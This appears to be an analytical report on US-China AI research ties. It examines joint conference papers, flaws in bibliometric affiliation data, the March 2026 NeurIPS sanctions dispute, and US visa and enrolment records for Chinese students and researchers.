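WIRED used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to scan the papers and identify links between the two countries, according to DevX's *WIRED Analyzes US-China AI Collaboration*. Codex makes it practical for a magazine to scan thousands of papers, but the result depends on how the program classifies institutions. Microsoft Research Asia is hard to classify. A paper it wrote with Tsinghua University would be purely Chinese if the program goes by the laboratory's location, but joint if it goes by the parent company. Yamauchi and Katsurai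 found that the laboratory collaborated with universities on 612 papers at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, more than any other company laboratory. With only 141 joint papers in WIRED's count, a few dozen cases like this would change the result noticeably.

WIRED's total includes many papers that have no author in either country. Measuring how much of China's own work at the conference involves Americans requires dividing by the number of papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution. The table shows the result if such papers made up 35, 40 or 50 percent of NeurIPS 2025. These percentages are assumptions, chosen to bracket China's share of author affiliations at ICLR a few months later.

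| Total | Papers in the total | Joint papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| All papers, 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |
| Papers with a Chinese-affiliated author, 2025, if 35% of all papers | 1,852 | 141 | 7.6% |
| The same, if 40% | 2,116 | 141 | 6.7% |
| The same, if 50% | 2,645 | 141 | 5.3% |

On any of these assumptions, more than nine in ten NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions had no American co-author. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University and a communications chair of NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that there had been "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. They were few as a proportion, but "if any" is too strong, since one conference had 141.

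WIRED also counted papers that used the other country's models. Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of more than 60 papers from US authors. Both companies publish the weights of these models, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download them. A researcher in Beijing can build on Llama without a visa, a contract or an American co-author. Much of the technical exchange between the two countries now takes this form, which is not included in counts of joint papers.

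### China's share of the conferences

AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, maps AI research and has analyzed who publishes at these conferences. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) covers every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and identifies Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three hubs of leading research. Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the most frequent affiliation, and KrASIA reports that Peking University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences came third and fourth. The Wire China, citing AI World, reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented that year.

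AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions supplied about 40 percent of author affiliations on poster papers at ICLR 2026, and American institutions about 30 percent. "Most" in the title therefore means more than any other country rather than a majority. Posters make up the bulk of the program. Among the 4 percent of papers that the organizers chose for talks, which reviewers rated highest, the proportions were reversed and the United States kept its lead.

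These percentages count affiliations, so a paper with four Chinese institutions counts more than a paper with one. AI World also changed its method between the two conferences, which could explain any apparent change in the results. For NeurIPS 2025 it used the affiliations that authors had registered on OpenReview, the peer-review website, and for ICLR 2026 it used the affiliations printed on the papers. Registered profiles can include secondary jobs. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to list every affiliation, including consulting work that takes up a fifth of their time.

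China's share of computer science publishing as a whole has also grown. The director of the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society that publishes many conference proceedings, told The Wire China that 40 percent of its 40,000 articles in 2025 had corresponding authors based in China, double the figure for 2020. As Chinese researchers write more of the papers, American conferences have more to lose from a rule that excludes them.

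### Thirteen conferences over 25 years

Li and colleagues cover the longest period, analyzing 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. They sorted the conferences into five subfields: general AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, and web search and information retrieval. The machine-learning group consists of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

From 2020 to 2024, US-China pairs made up about 12.4 percent of international collaboration across the five subfields, more than any other pair of countries. This figure cannot be compared directly with WIRED's 3 percent because its total excludes the many papers written within one country. The US-China share was highest in web search and information retrieval, at about 15 percent. It was only about 8 percent in machine learning, where Americans worked more with colleagues in Britain and Germany.

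Li and colleagues measured international collaboration in two ways, one of which was the percentage of papers with authors in more than one country. By 2020 to 2024, this percentage had risen to 40 percent in computer vision, 38 percent in web search and 31 percent in natural language processing. In machine learning, it fell sharply, to well below the other subfields.

The second measure looks at pairs of authors. A paper with n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if m of those pairs cross a border, its score is

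m ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

On this measure most subfields peaked between 2010 and 2014 and then declined. Machine learning fell furthest, to 4.952 percent in 2020 to 2024.

Part of that general decline comes from larger teams. If a team of n authors has one foreign member, n − 1 of its pairs cross a border, and the formula reduces to 2/n. A team of three with one foreign member scores 67 percent, and a team of five scores 40 percent. Teams grew in every subfield, and in general AI the average rose from 2.5 authors per paper to 4.5. The score can therefore fall while the proportion of international papers rises, as it did in computer vision. Team size cannot account for the decline in machine learning, where international collaboration fell on both measures.

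Li and colleagues "speculate" that worsening US-China relations contributed. They later treat this as confirmed, citing the AI Index's finding that the number of joint papers grew slowly in 2021. But that finding covers all of AI, with no separate figure for machine learning.

Politics also does not explain the pattern across subfields well. The pair measure began to decline in most of them after 2014, several years before the restrictions of 2018. International papers in computer vision kept increasing, although that subfield should have been affected most if security policy were the main cause. Computer vision is the technology behind facial recognition, and SenseTime and Megvii, two of the Chinese AI companies that the United States restricted in 2019, specialize in it.

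### Could missing records explain the fall?

The same study also found a steep drop in industry collaboration in machine learning, to 11.430 percent of papers in 2020 to 2024, which points to a different cause. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved their research in-house. But their measure counts any paper with at least one industry-affiliated author, so it would include a paper written entirely inside Google. In-house research should not lower the figure unless companies also stopped publishing, and Google was still the second most frequent affiliation at NeurIPS in 2025.

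Li and colleagues took their records from OpenAlex, where missing affiliations can make a company's paper look academic and a joint paper look domestic, which would lower both figures.

The study's own lists of highly cited papers contain missing and incorrect affiliations. The papers that introduced PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, and BERT, a well-known language model from Google, appear with no institution for their first authors. Sentence-BERT appears with a first author at Ubiquitous Energy, an American solar company. The author worked at the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing Lab in Darmstadt, Germany, and the index apparently matched the wrong name. Li and colleagues discuss errors in author names and citation counts but not missing affiliations.

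*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, a 2025 study of language-model research, also found affiliations in OpenAlex for only some of its papers and had to use a language model to extract the rest from the papers' first pages. The gaps may be worse for China. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that only 44 percent of the Chinese journal articles it studied in OpenAlex had a linked institution.

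Missing data can explain a fall, however, only if the gaps grew. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) reports that at the start of the period, from 2000 to 2005, more than 60 percent of each year's records across OpenAlex already had no country. Records of machine learning conference papers may have become poorer since Microsoft stopped updating its index, Microsoft Academic Graph, after 2021. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) notes that a sizable part of OpenAlex's content came from that index, but the effect on conference records remains a hypothesis.

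WIRED's count allows a rough check. In a team of five with one foreign member, 40 percent of the pairs cross a border. If that team is typical and about 5 percent of all pairs cross a border, roughly one machine-learning paper in eight is international. If 8 percent of those are US-China papers, they should make up about 1 percent of all machine-learning papers. WIRED found 3 percent at NeurIPS 2024. The years do not match exactly, and papers from three or more countries complicate the calculation, but a threefold gap is large. Such a gap would be expected if many machine-learning papers in the data lacked affiliations.

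Some of the fall in industry collaboration may still be real. Yamauchi and Katsurai, who took affiliations from the papers themselves, found that the share of papers written jointly by companies and universities rose from 2018 to about 2021 and then declined. The decline they found was milder, and their data cover AAAI and IJCAI rather than the machine-learning conferences.

The machine-learning figures are therefore poor evidence of decoupling until someone repeats the count using the text of the papers themselves. The 12.4 percent figure is more reliable because it compares only collaborations whose countries are known, though it would be too low if Chinese affiliations are missing more often than others. Marina Zhang's study places the peak of US-China AI collaboration in 2017–2021, and she is quoted in The Wire China narrowing it to 2019, the same year as the peak for critical technologies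 in general.

### Five days in March 2026

The largest public dispute over Chinese participation in an AI conference began with a link in the handbook that the San Diego-based NeurIPS Foundation released for authors and reviewers on March 23, 2026. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The foundation could not provide "services," including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations. To identify those organizations, the handbook linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. The tool returns matches for major Chinese technology companies, including Huawei, SenseTime and Megvii.

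On Wednesday, March 25, the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it unless the rule changed. Conferences depend on thousands of volunteer reviewers, so withholding that work could disrupt NeurIPS as well as register a protest. Two Tencent researchers, Tu Zhaopeng and Chang Heng, declined senior roles at the conference. Some people outside China also declined to work for it, including Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois, who refused to review for the first time since 2020.

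On Thursday, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee either. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that she had no tie to a listed institution or a sanctioned country but considered the policy absurd and unfair. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, also condemned the rule. Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* quotes CAST's warning that any conference "tainted by political sycophancy" would lose researchers' respect.

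On March 27, NeurIPS apologized and replaced the link. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said that "there was never an intention to restrict participation beyond our mandatory compliance obligations." Papers were not due until May, so the organizers had not yet rejected any submissions under the broader rule.

The same day, CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer fund scholars' attendance at NeurIPS 2026 and would redirect the money to conferences in China or to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars." It would also stop recognizing NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, but would still acknowledge a paper's influence if a Chinese national society had evaluated it.

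The China Computer Federation had made its boycott conditional on the rule, which was dropped within two days. CAST's statement set no such condition. According to The Wire China, CAST maintained its position after the apology.

### Which sanctions list applied

NeurIPS had to follow OFAC's SDN list, but it linked to a search tool that also covers several Treasury lists with narrower restrictions. Press accounts of the dispute often confuse the two. The SDN list names people and organizations whose property the US government has blocked, and Americans generally may not deal with them at all. One of the other lists names companies linked to China's military and surveillance industries. Under its restrictions, Americans may not trade these companies' securities but may review a paper by an employee.

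| List | US department | What it restricts | In the search tool? | Effect at NeurIPS after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings | Yes | Submissions barred |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Trading the companies' securities | Yes | Submissions accepted |
| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of US technology | No | Submissions accepted |

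Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC are on the second of these lists. The AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article wrongly places all five on the SDN list. If they were on that list, the correction would not have affected them. Yicai Global describes the original rule as limited to the SDN list and says the list includes about 873 Chinese entities. The Wire China describes the SDN list as a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups, but it also includes companies that Washington has sanctioned for other reasons, such as trade with Iran.

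NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes anyone on the SDN list and any person or institution that the foundation "reasonably believes" is affiliated with someone on it. It accepts institutions in the "Non-SDN" category. NeurIPS added to the confusion by attributing the lists to the State Department in both the policy and the revised handbook. OFAC, which maintains the lists, is part of the Treasury.

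Whether the law requires even the narrower exclusion is also debatable. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to ask permission to edit papers from countries under US embargo. The Transmitter reports that the reversal let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. NeurIPS treats peer review as a prohibited service, which may be compatible with the 2004 decision because that decision concerned authors in embargoed countries rather than named individuals and organizations. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, suggested that the organizers at least tell researchers whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

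The private foundation behind NeurIPS excluded Huawei's researchers without a government order. This went further than the law required, probably because the foundation's lawyers preferred a rule that was too broad to one that was too narrow. This decoupling was defensive, and the organizers could reverse it in days because it was their own decision. CAST's response was deliberate and lasted longer.

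### What Chinese researchers did next

After the apology, one Chinese researcher told The Wire China that he was still unsure whether to submit to NeurIPS, partly because his co-authors worked at institutions and companies with different constraints. Another, who had served as a NeurIPS area chair, a senior role in peer review, said that many of his peers had decided against submitting because they feared a NeurIPS paper would seem "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Both spoke anonymously, and two accounts are not enough to establish how common such decisions were. The second researcher also said that CAST and other national bodies had approached the organizers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making those conferences more competitive.

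The totals for December rule out a complete boycott. NeurIPS accepted 49 percent more main-track papers in 2026 than in 2025. If Chinese institutions had contributed to about 40 percent of the 2025 papers and then withdrawn entirely, the number of papers from everyone else would have had to rise to about two and a half times its 2025 level. The growth could still hide a partial boycott, because Sokolov and Kogan do not break down their paper and attendance totals by country.

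Some Chinese scientists stayed in prominent roles. The conference lists Yisen Wang of Peking University as a tutorial chair. Liu Tie-Yan, who spent much of his career at Microsoft Research Asia, became the first invited speaker from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to the Chinese portal NetEase (网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026)). The invitation shows that neither the organizers nor Liu had cut ties, though one invitation is weak evidence about thousands of authors.

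Before IJCAI met in August 2026, the China Computer Federation lowered the conference's place in the ranking that Chinese researchers use to judge where to publish. The downgrade did not reduce Chinese submissions, and Chinese researchers still submitted the most papers of any group, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*). If researchers responded to CAST's measures in the same way, the effect on NeurIPS would have been small. But the comparison may understate the pressure on researchers, because the downgrade concerned a conference's standing, while the NeurIPS dispute had become a question of national loyalty.

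### Venues and visas

Researchers may publish at a conference without attending it, or the reverse. NeurIPS 2025, held in San Diego with satellite events in Mexico City and Copenhagen, had about 25,000 attendees, more than six times as many as in 2015. The main 2026 conference was in Sydney from December 6 to 12, and NeurIPS's October newsletter (2026) lists official satellites in Atlanta and Paris from December 9 to 13. Sokolov and Kogan put 2026 attendance at about 35,000, but they published that number on the second day in Sydney, before either satellite had opened, so it probably reflects registrations or expectations.

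Most of the 2026 program took place outside the United States. Sydney hosted 48 of the 102 workshops (smaller meetings on particular topics), Paris 28 and Atlanta 26. In its workshop announcement, NeurIPS (2026) said it had asked organizers where they wanted to meet and that nearly all got their first choice. It also asked authors for their preferences on presenting papers.

The choice of venues clearly helps researchers who cannot get an American visa, but it may also reduce contact between Chinese and American researchers. If most Chinese authors choose Sydney or Paris and many Americans choose Atlanta, they will attend the same conference without meeting. A breakdown of attendance by venue and country would show whether this happened.

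Moving a conference out of the United States does not remove visa problems. Chinese citizens also need visas for Australia and France, and Leiphone reported that visas had kept Chinese authors away from IJCAI's 2026 meeting, which was scheduled for Bremen, Germany. Researchers from other countries face similar obstacles. Roudi, who was born in Iran, told The Transmitter that he had never attended NeurIPS, partly because a US visa takes so long to obtain. These accounts show that visas keep some authors away, but they do not include a refusal rate, and a refusal rate would not count authors who never apply because the process looks hopeless.

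Some scientists have proposed moving conferences out of the United States, an idea supported by Roudi and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. A foreign venue can help with visas, but US sanctions apply to NeurIPS wherever it is held because the foundation that runs it is American. The 2026 dispute, for example, concerned a conference in Sydney. Only a foreign organizer would take the conference largely outside US sanctions law, and even then American reviewers would still have to obey it.

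## Visa and travel records: who could still move

Visas affect joint research more through long stays than through conference trips. A Chinese student who takes a doctorate in California often keeps writing papers with former classmates in Beijing. AlShebli and colleagues found this pattern among AI scientists who had moved between the two countries. The US government publishes extensive data on visa recipients, but none of its records lists AI researchers separately.

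### What the records contain

The State Department's monthly table, *Nonimmigrant Visa Issuances by Nationality*, counts visas only by nationality and visa class. Most foreign students travel on an F-1 visa, while visiting scholars usually hold a J-1 exchange visa. The F-1 total for Chinese nationals therefore combines machine learning students with those in unrelated fields, such as music.

Refusals are even harder to interpret. The State Department's annual table, *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*, sorts them by legal ground but not by nationality or field. Many are also not final. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that consular officers may not put an application on hold, so they must formally refuse it while they make further checks. In fiscal year 2022, the ground that includes these cases accounted for 728,558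 findings against applicants for temporary visas, and applicants overcame 585,467 such findings that year. These totals don't separate a Chinese doctoral student who gets a visa after a six-month security check from an applicant who forgot a document.

Two other sources count students who have already arrived. Universities report each foreign student's level and field to the Department of Homeland Security through a database called SEVIS. But AI students are spread across computer science, statistics and engineering, and the database does not cover researchers on work visas or with permanent residence. Open Doors, an annual survey by the nonprofit Institute of International Education, has the longest consistent series. Its totals include graduates on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work temporarily in their field of study. Its closest category to AI is mathematics and computer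 science.

### Proclamation 10043

The main US entry ban on Chinese researchers dates from May 29, 2020. Under the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), the ban applies to a person who meets all of these conditions:

1. The person is a national of the People's Republic of China.
2. The person wants to enter on an F or J visa to study or do research.
3. The purpose is not undergraduate study.
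4. The person receives funding from a certain kind of Chinese organization, or works, studies or does research there or on its behalf, or has done so in the past.
5. That organization "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy.

The last condition is the hardest to apply. According to BAL's *US proclamation issued to restrict entry of certain Chinese nationals*, a law firm's summary, the proclamation defines military-civil fusion as actions by or at the behest of China to acquire foreign technologies, especially critical and emerging ones, and divert them to its military. The test depends more on the institution than on the person. A student who spent four years working only on medical images at a university with military ties still meets conditions 4 and 5. Past attendance counts, so leaving the university doesn't change this.

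The proclamation exempts permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy. The last exemption is unlikely to help AI researchers much, because the US government lists AI as a critical and emerging technology. The ban covers only F and J visas, so a graduate of a listed university could still take a job at an American AI company on a work visa, or attend a conference on a business visa, if a consular officer approved the application on other grounds.

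Applicants could not check whether the proclamation covered their university. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found the proclamation's scope unclear because several key terms were undefined. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* noted in May 2021 that the State Department had still not published its criteria. Students therefore worked out the list from each other's refusals. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021), a China Daily article, quotes a handwritten note that gave the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology." *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, adds Beihang University and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which, like the Harbin institute, teach computer science on a large scale.

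The ban has remained in force through two changes of president. The University of Massachusetts (2020) was still updating its guidance on the ban in August 2024, and Huxiu described it as a current obstacle on November 30, 2026.

### How many people the ban stopped

Before the government had published any results, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) considered several ways officials might define military-civil fusion and estimated that the ban would keep 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese students a year out of American graduate programs. CSET put that at 16 to 27 percent of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began graduate study each year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

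Recorded refusals are well below this. The US broadcaster VOA reports 1,964 in fiscal year 2021, equal to about 2 percent of the student visas issued to Chinese nationals that year. That percentage understates the ban's effect, because most of those visas went to people the ban didn't cover, such as undergraduates. The refusals equal about 10 percent of CSET's 19,000 new STEM graduate students, though this figure is rough because some of the people refused were visiting researchers rather than students.

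For later years, the State Department's tables give only upper limits on refusals under Proclamation 10043. The 2022 table has a single row for all presidential proclamations that suspend entry, with 1,764 findings against temporary visitors of all nationalities. The Cato Institute's *Record quarter million international students denied visas* estimates that about 1,600 of the 2022 refusals came under Proclamation 10043. The row's total fell to 1,209 in the 2023 table and 1,102 in the 2024 table. If officials continued to record Proclamation 10043 cases in that row, refusals under the ban fell by more than 40 percent in three years.

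The pandemic does not explain the gap between CSET's estimate and the outcome. Consulates in China resumed student visas only in May 2021, after a 16-month suspension, yet refusals were highest that year and fell as travel recovered. One possible reason for the gap is that officials listed fewer universities than CSET expected. Another is that students from the best-known listed universities stopped applying, and the Cato Institute is confident that the ban deters many more people than it formally stops. A student who applies to Singapore instead does not appear in American visa records, so the refusals are a minimum for the ban's effect. CSET's range is still a plausible estimate of the whole effect, but nobody has confirmed it.

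The proclamation also directed the State Department to consider revoking existing visas. The department had revoked more than 1,000 by the autumn of 2020, according to VOA.

### The measures of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration added several measures, most of which apply to all nationalities. A policy digest from NAFSA, the US association of international educators, lists the 2026 measures. NAFSA opposes most of them and is a plaintiff in some of the lawsuits.

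| Date | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2025 | The State Department stops scheduling student visa interviews | Interviews resume, with a demand that applicants make their social media public |
| May 28, 2025 | Secretary of State Marco Rubio announces visa revocations for Chinese students | The department publishes no count for Chinese students |
| September 2025 | A proclamation requires $100,000 for each H-1B work visa petition for a person outside the US | A court blocks it in June 2026; the president extends it in September 2026 |
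| July 17, 2026 | A rule replaces open-ended student stays with fixed periods | A court suspends it in September and sets it aside on November 16 |
| August 12, 2026 | The government narrows eligibility for work placements during a degree | University groups sue in October |
| By September 2026 | A proposed rule would add $103,265 to H-1B petitions under the annual cap | Still a proposal |
| October 7, 2026 | A proposed rule would charge universities $70,000 before a student's first OPT recommendation | Public comment closes on November 9 |

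Rubio's May 28 announcement was the only one of these aimed at China. The Conference Board's *US Department of Education Increases Scrutiny of International Student Visas* places it one day after the interview pause, at the height of the application season. Its targets included students with connections to the Chinese Communist Party and those in "critical fields," a vague term. The Niskanen Center's *How will revoking Chinese student visas actually work?* calculated that a policy covering all 18 technologies on the government's critical list would affect more than 100,000, or about 36 percent, of the students from China and Hong Kong. Nearly any reading of "critical fields" would include AI students.

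The State Department's 2025 visa revocations affected at most a small share of the Chinese students in the United States. By December 2025 the department had revoked 85,000 visas of all kinds that year, including more than 8,000 student visas, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Revokes 85,000 Visas In 2025 Amid Heightened Public Safety Measures* (2025). The main reasons were drunk driving, assault and theft. VI Consortium's *Student Visas, Criminal Convictions and Country Bans Drive Sharp Rise* reports that the department declined to break the total down by nationality. Even if all 8,000 students had been Chinese, they would have made up about 3 percent of the Chinese students in the country. Total revocations since January 2025 reached 175,000 by August 2026, and the department attributed most of them to alleged crimes, according to FOX6's *Trump's State Department revoked 175,000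 visas since January 2025* (2026).

The tone changed within months, when Trump promised visas for 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US* suggests that he may have been reacting to concern about falling demand. The promise did not raise enrolment, and Huxiu reports that tighter screening of Chinese applicants in critical fields continued.

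New visas show a larger effect than revocations. From May to August 2025 the United States issued 40,034 F-1 visas to Chinese students, down 34 percent from 61,075 in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). Caixin Global's *US student visas for Chinese and Indian nationals plummet under Trump* (2026) reports that visas for Indian students, whom Rubio had not threatened, fell by nearly two-thirds, so the interview pause and stricter vetting worldwide are more likely than Rubio's announcement to be the main causes.

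The H-1B payment matters for AI because companies and universities use this visa to hire foreign researchers. It applied only to people outside the country, so it would have made hiring someone from Beijing much more expensive without affecting a Chinese graduate already in Boston. The proposed $103,265 fee would also cover people already in the country, but companies would pay most of it because universities are exempt from the annual cap. The OPT fee, if it takes effect, would directly affect new graduates. More than 61,000 Chinese graduates were on OPT in 2025/26.

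### Chinese students and scholars in the United States

The figures below come from Open Doors' *China Fact Sheet 2025* (2026), except those for the latest year, which come from Childs (2026), the institute's announcement of the next report. The last column counts Americans who studied in China for credit at their home institutions.

| Academic year | Chinese students in the US | Americans studying in China |
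|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 363,341 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 369,548 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 372,532 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 317,299 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 290,086 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 289,526 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 277,398 | 1,749 |
| 2024/25 | 265,919 | – |
| 2025/26 | 254,458 | – |

The number of Chinese students has fallen by 32 percent since its peak. About 70 percent of that fall came in the first two years, when the pandemic closed borders and consulates. The decline has been slower since then. The number fell by about 11,500 in the year after Rubio's announcement, similar to the drop in each of the two years before it.

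The loss to research is also smaller than the fall in the total. Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), an analysis of the Open Doors data, shows that the number of Chinese undergraduates has halved from its peak to 74,594, while the number of graduate students has fallen by only 17 percent, to 114,043. Graduate students write most student papers. The share of Chinese students taking business degrees has fallen from 29 percent to 10.7 percent, while the share in mathematics and computer science has risen to 23.3 percent, or about 59,000 people. They make up roughly a fifth of all international students in those subjects. Only some of them work on AI, but the subjects closest to AI have fared better than business.

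Enrolment reacts slowly to visa policy, because a doctoral student admitted in 2021 may still be enrolled in 2026. After summer visas fell by 34 percent, the number of Chinese graduate students fell by only 5 percent. If arrivals stay low, the total will keep falling for years as earlier cohorts graduate. Figures for autumn 2026, which cover all nationalities, suggest that arrivals are staying low. New international enrolments fell by 15 percent in a survey of 809 institutions, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Arrivals on student visas in August 2026 were 28 percent lower than two years earlier.

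Cuts to federal research funding, as well as visa rules, limit how many Chinese students can come to the United States. The cuts leave American universities with fewer places to offer, and Chinese applicants turned away for lack of money never reach the visa stage. Huxiu reports that the number of new doctoral students fell by 11 percent at 42 leading research universities, and that MIT's graduate intake was nearly 20 percent smaller than in 2024.

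Visiting scholars are fewer than students but more likely to write papers during their stay. The trade publication The PIE News (2022) reports 26,254 Chinese scholars in the United States in 2020/21, almost 40 percent fewer than a year before. The number has probably recovered somewhat since. J visas for Chinese nationals, which cover scholars and other exchange visitors, rose 34 percent between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to Open Doors.

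### Following named AI researchers

Since none of these series isolates AI, the best evidence comes from studies that look up individual researchers. The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the Chicago-based Paulson Institute, sampled 675 authors of NeurIPS 2019 papers and recorded where each had studied and worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. In the sample, 100 researchers were of Chinese origin and worked at US institutions.

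Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked up those 100 people again six years later for *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They found 87 still at US institutions, 10 at Chinese companies or universities, and 3 in other countries. Of those 87 people, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

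The result of 87 out of 100 is close to the historical norm. WUTC (2025), a public radio station, cites a CSET study which found that about 90 percent of Chinese nationals who studied STEM subjects in the United States between 2000 and 2015 stayed to work. The result is compatible with a true rate of about 79 to 92 percent, so there is no sign that leading AI researchers became more likely to leave, but a sample of 100 could easily have missed a modest increase.

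The sample also favors people who had reasons to stay. By 2019 they had published at the field's top conference and had jobs or doctoral places in the United States, and many now have tenure or a senior post at a company such as Google or Nvidia. A student who finished a doctorate in 2024 and faced the visa rules of 2025 is in a weaker position, and nobody has followed that group. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies across many disciplines that found a sharp rise in departures of Chinese-origin scientists. AI may be an exception because American companies pay so well and have the most computing power.

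The loss also depends on who returned. Of the ten who did, two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi.

Arrivals have changed far more than departures. MacroPolo (2019), the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, counted about 2,800 Chinese authors at NeurIPS over the previous decade, of whom about 1,700 (61 percent) worked in the United States. In the 2019 tracker, 56 percent of Chinese-origin authors were at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the next tracker, based on NeurIPS 2022, found more of them staying in China but gave no percentage.

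Other published figures allow an estimate of how many Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States. In 2022, US institutions employed 42 percent of the authors sampled, and KrASIA reports that 38 percent of the top researchers at US organizations had graduated from Chinese universities. Together, these figures imply that about 16 percent of the sample were graduates of Chinese universities working at US institutions. People of Chinese origin made up nearly half of the sample, so only about a third of them were in the United States, down from more than half three years earlier.

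The same calculation for 2019 also gives 16 percent of all authors (59 percent were at US institutions, and 27 percent of those were of Chinese origin). Chinese-origin researchers in the United States therefore kept their share of the field's leading authors. The number grew in China, where universities and companies had become good enough that a talented graduate no longer needed to leave. On this evidence, much of the apparent loss up to 2022 came from China's growth. At least for this period, that fits the account of a long divergence better than the account in which politics cut existing ties. Most authors at NeurIPS 2022 had chosen where to study before Proclamation 10043 or soon after it, so the trackers cannot show the effect of the later visa rules.

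### Leaving and entering China

China's limits on travel are harder to document, because the government has published no rule for AI researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The following month, the technology site The Information reported that the parent company of the Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected. The Journal described advice rather than a formal ban. If the reports are right, the limits fall on senior company staff who might travel for a week rather than enroll for a degree, the group that American visa data cover least well.

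Chinese policy toward foreigners has moved in the other direction. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers from abroad, who can apply without an employer's invitation. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping has also called for 100,000 young Americans to visit China. Some American specialists replied that the benefits might not outweigh the risks to students.

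Few Americans study in China. Their number fell from 11,639 in 2018/19 to 211 in 2021/22, while China's borders were closed, and had recovered to only 1,749 by 2023/24. *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026) cites a report from the nonprofit US-China Education Trust that puts the number below 2,000 in 2026. *China attracts 380,000 international students in 2024-2025* (汪, 2026) quotes an official who gives that total for all foreign students, so Americans were probably less than 1 percent of them. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that in late 2025 the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30 percent of what it was before the pandemic.

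The loss of American students in China probably has little direct effect on AI papers, since many of those who go are undergraduates learning Chinese. It matters more for the number of Americans who can later read Chinese research and deal with Chinese laboratories. The Open Doors figures leave out Americans who enroll for full degrees at Chinese universities and scientists who take jobs there.

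## Natural experiments and surveys: what reduced joint work

Paper counts and visa records show that research ties between the two countries weakened, but several possible causes emerged at almost the same time. In 2018 US agencies began to investigate scientists with Chinese connections, and visa rules tightened. In 2020 the pandemic closed borders. Meanwhile, China's scientists came to need foreign partners less. In AI, commercial secrecy may matter too. For example, OpenAI did not disclose the size or architecture of its GPT-4 model in 2023. Any of these could have reduced joint work, and the decline alone is not enough to tell which did.

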